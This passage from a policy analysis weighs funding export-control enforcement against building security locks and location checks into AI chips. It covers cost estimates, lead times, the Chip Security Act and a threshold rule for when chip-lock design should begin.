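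The proof by Barth and colleagues assumes that no single attack can be catastrophic, that the defender sees past attacks, and that the defender can move money without penalty. They advise against overreacting to the latest attack, and would give older attacks less and less weight without ignoring them. Following this advice, BIS would respond to the Super Micro case by moving some, but not all, of its agents to cases involving server builders.

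Investigators fit these conditions fairly well. BIS can move an agent from Malaysian shell companies to Thai ones within months, although hiring and training new agents takes longer. The condition they meet least well is seeing the attacks, because successful smuggling goes unreported and BIS may learn of a scheme only years later. Late discovery also does more harm than it would at a bank, because BIS can't disable an ungoverned chip that has already reached China the way a bank can cancel a stolen card.

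### Why long lead times weaken the lesson

A company that releases a new chip every two years gets only about five chances in a decade to learn from attacks. Suppose attackers have three routes, each of which costs them nothing at first, and the designer must spend 1, 2 and 4 units respectively to raise the cost of each route by 1. The best fixed defense divides a budget B so that every route costs the attacker B/7. By a formula that Barth and colleagues prove, a defender who learns from attacks falls short of this by at most 0.025B on average after 1,000 attacks, or 18% of B/7. After five attacks, the limit on the shortfall is 0.67B, which is far more than B/7, so the formula guarantees nothing. This is a worst-case limit, and a sensible designer would probably do much better.

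Hardware spending also fails the condition that money can be moved later. Once a company has designed a lock and built it into a million chips, nobody can spend that money on investigators instead. Böhme and Moore find that when defenses need a large upfront investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them before any attack. This result fits chips better than the advice to wait.

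A simple comparison shows how much lead time matters. Let R be the cost of designing a lock, D the damage from each year without one when it is needed, and L the number of years it takes to get locked chips into use. Starting now costs R for certain. Waiting until the need is clear costs R + L × D, but only if the need arises. The government should start now if

chance that the lock is needed > R / (R + L × D)

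Suppose, for illustration, that R is 10 and D is 20. If the lock takes four years, the government should start now when it thinks the chance of needing one is above 10/90, or 11%. If the lock took only six months, the threshold would be 10/20, or 50%, and waiting would often be wiser. Waiting would also let designers learn more about the attacks they had to stop, an advantage the formula leaves out.

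It applies to designing the lock, not to putting it in every chip. O'Gara and colleagues argue that because changes take so long, technical research "cannot be purely reactive". They propose that researchers prepare tools now and that governments and developers decide later whether to use them. They also prefer mechanisms that makers can add to chips already in use, since a major redesign could take years to reach production.

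Early work can also reduce uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to include money spent while a system is still being designed. In the extended model, this spending raises the attacker's costs and gives the defender a better idea of where the weaknesses are. The prize that CNAS proposes for finding flaws in chips would do both. If the results suggested that tampering is expensive, the government could stop hardening the chips sooner, and if they suggested it is cheap, the government would find out before buyers did.

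The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act on Congress.wiki would have required an estimate of that cost within a year, but Commerce would now have two years to produce it. Representative Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, already plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, Newsroom America reports. If chipmakers wait until such a bill passes to start designing locks, they will still have the full lead time ahead of them.

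### What hardware costs and how long it takes

Published cost estimates cover location checks much better than locks. The earlier estimate of under $1 million for a software system comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The larger estimate, up to $12.5 million a year, assumes 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At that price, 40 servers would cost $1 million a year, so the two estimates must assume different prices as well as different numbers of servers. Both estimates are small compared with the value of the chips.

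The lead times Ansari cites for built-in mechanisms come from earlier work, and CNAS gives the same range for development, so these are not two independent estimates.

| Mechanism | Development | Cost per chip | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software location checks | Under $1 million, or up to $12.5 million a year with many servers | Very little | Possibly six months |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 person-years | No published figure | 1 to 3 years |
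| Security blocks spread across the chip | No published figure | Under 1% of chip area | 2 to 3 years is typical of major redesigns |
| Hardened on-chip mechanisms in general | No published figure | 5% to 10%, as an illustration | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread |

The enclosure figures come from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. At $240,000 per engineer per year, which is what a BIS employee costs, the design work would cost between $480,000 and $2.4 million. Specialist chip engineers probably cost more, and this estimate excludes manufacturing the enclosures. If work on hardened mechanisms began in January 2027, they would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031, and widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

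O'Gara and colleagues give no cost per chip but think it plausible that the increase would be a small percentage, since the chips are already so expensive. How small matters a great deal. Suppose a lock added $10,000 per chip to the cost of tampering, the low end of what Petrie's billion-dollar opponent could spend, and exporters shipped a million chips a year at $40,000 each:

- If the lock cost 5% of the price, or $2,000 a chip, each $1,000 added to the cost of tampering would take $200 million a year.
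- If it cost 0.5%, the share of transistors that Petrie's security blocks would need, each $1,000 would take $20 million a year.

In the earlier enforcement example, $179 million a year for more BIS staff added $2,500 to the cost of smuggling a chip, or about $72 million per $1,000. Hardening could therefore be almost three times as expensive as enforcement or less than a third as expensive. All of these figures are rough, because the enforcement figure assumes that doubling the staff doubles the chance of detection, and the 0.5% leaves out the design work, the audits and the service that would issue licenses. Until someone narrows the range, nobody can say whether 4 units is realistic for tampering when smuggling takes 2.

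A location check is hardware spending too, but it mainly raises the cost of smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check would let BIS act faster and more precisely. In the enforcement example, a smuggler would lose $50,000 per chip if caught. A check that cost $12.5 million a year would do as much per dollar as new agents if it raised the chance of detection by about a third of a percentage point. That increase looks easy to achieve, provided investigators have time to follow up on the signals.

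### Who pays

Chipmakers and their customers would pay for most hardening, so hardware security and enforcement don't share a single budget. If Congress dropped a hardening requirement that cost those companies $2 billion, BIS would not receive any of the money.

Official estimates cover only part of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, enough for ten employees to write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The office doesn't count security mechanisms on licensed exports as a mandate on companies, because exporters can't presume that BIS will approve a sale. It does count a requirement that other firms give Commerce information, but expects this to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant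 mandate.

The estimate includes little money for following up on what the mechanisms detect. The office expects very few additional people to face penalties and less than $500,000 in extra revenue by 2036. This forecast could be right if the act mostly deters smugglers.

Counting only public money can reverse the order of spending. In the example with uncertain costs, hardening returned 0.025 per unit spent because it took 4 units to add 1 to the cost of tampering. If chipmakers paid 3.9 of those units and the government paid 0.1, hardening would return 1 per public unit, more than the 0.6 for renting. A lawmaker looking only at the federal budget would choose hardening first, although the country would get far less for its money.

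A rule on chipmakers can still be worth adopting even if investigators would be a better use of the same money. If Congress won't give BIS more money, the choice is between the rule and nothing. Whether the rule raises restricted buyers' costs enough to justify the burden on everyone else is therefore a separate question from where BIS should spend its next dollar.

The two kinds of cost also overlap, since exporters already pay to check their customers, which is enforcement work. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would run the location checks and notify the government only after confirming a diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund. They would therefore pay to sort out false alarms, saving investigators time. But a company might be slow to confirm that a valued customer had diverted its chips.

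The June amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require Commerce to analyze the mechanisms' costs and recommend a set that is effective, feasible and cost-effective. Comparing mechanisms only with one another would not show whether hiring more investigators would achieve more. Congress could make the comparison with investigators matter by funding both from one budget. A fee of $300 on each of a million exported chips would raise $300 million, about as much as BIS has requested for enforcement in 2027. At $40,000 a chip, the fee would be 0.75% of the price, compared with the illustrative 5% for hardening.

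### The rule behind each view

Hardening chips only until tampering costs as much as the cheapest other way around export controls means spending nothing on tamper resistance until renting and smuggling cost as much as tampering, which takes 15 units in the example. This policy is right if the government knows the costs well, most buyers face the same choices, the cheap routes can supply everyone, and hardware can be improved quickly once tampering becomes attractive. Published lead times suggest that hardware can't be improved that quickly.

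Up to those 15 units, putting enforcement first leads to the same spending. Its advocates would spend each additional dollar on investigators while that brings the highest return, then reassign them as smugglers change their methods. This is right if extra agents raise the chance of detection and while most smuggled chips have no security mechanism to defeat, as is the case now. The argument weakens once smuggling costs more than the next alternative, or once most useful chips have such a mechanism.

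Putting hardware first makes the most sense as a rule about when to start. Designers should begin once the chance of needing a lock exceeds R / (R + L × D). That threshold can be low when a lock takes years to build and spread. Installing the lock in every chip also requires that restricted buyers want recent chips, that the mechanism survives skilled attack, and that the cost per chip is closer to 0.5% than to 5%. Software location checks don't have to meet all these conditions, because they are cheap and could be ready within months.

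On the view that home-made chips and licensed sales set the limit, the government should stop spending once the other routes cost as much as the cheapest fixed route, which happens at 29 units of spending in the example. This is right if buyers can get as many of those chips as they want and the chips do the same work. If Chinese factories could supply only 30% of demand at a cost of 12, spending beyond 29 units would still raise the cost of the other 70%. Each extra 7 units would add 0.7 to the average buyer's cost, a return of 0.1 per unit instead of zero.
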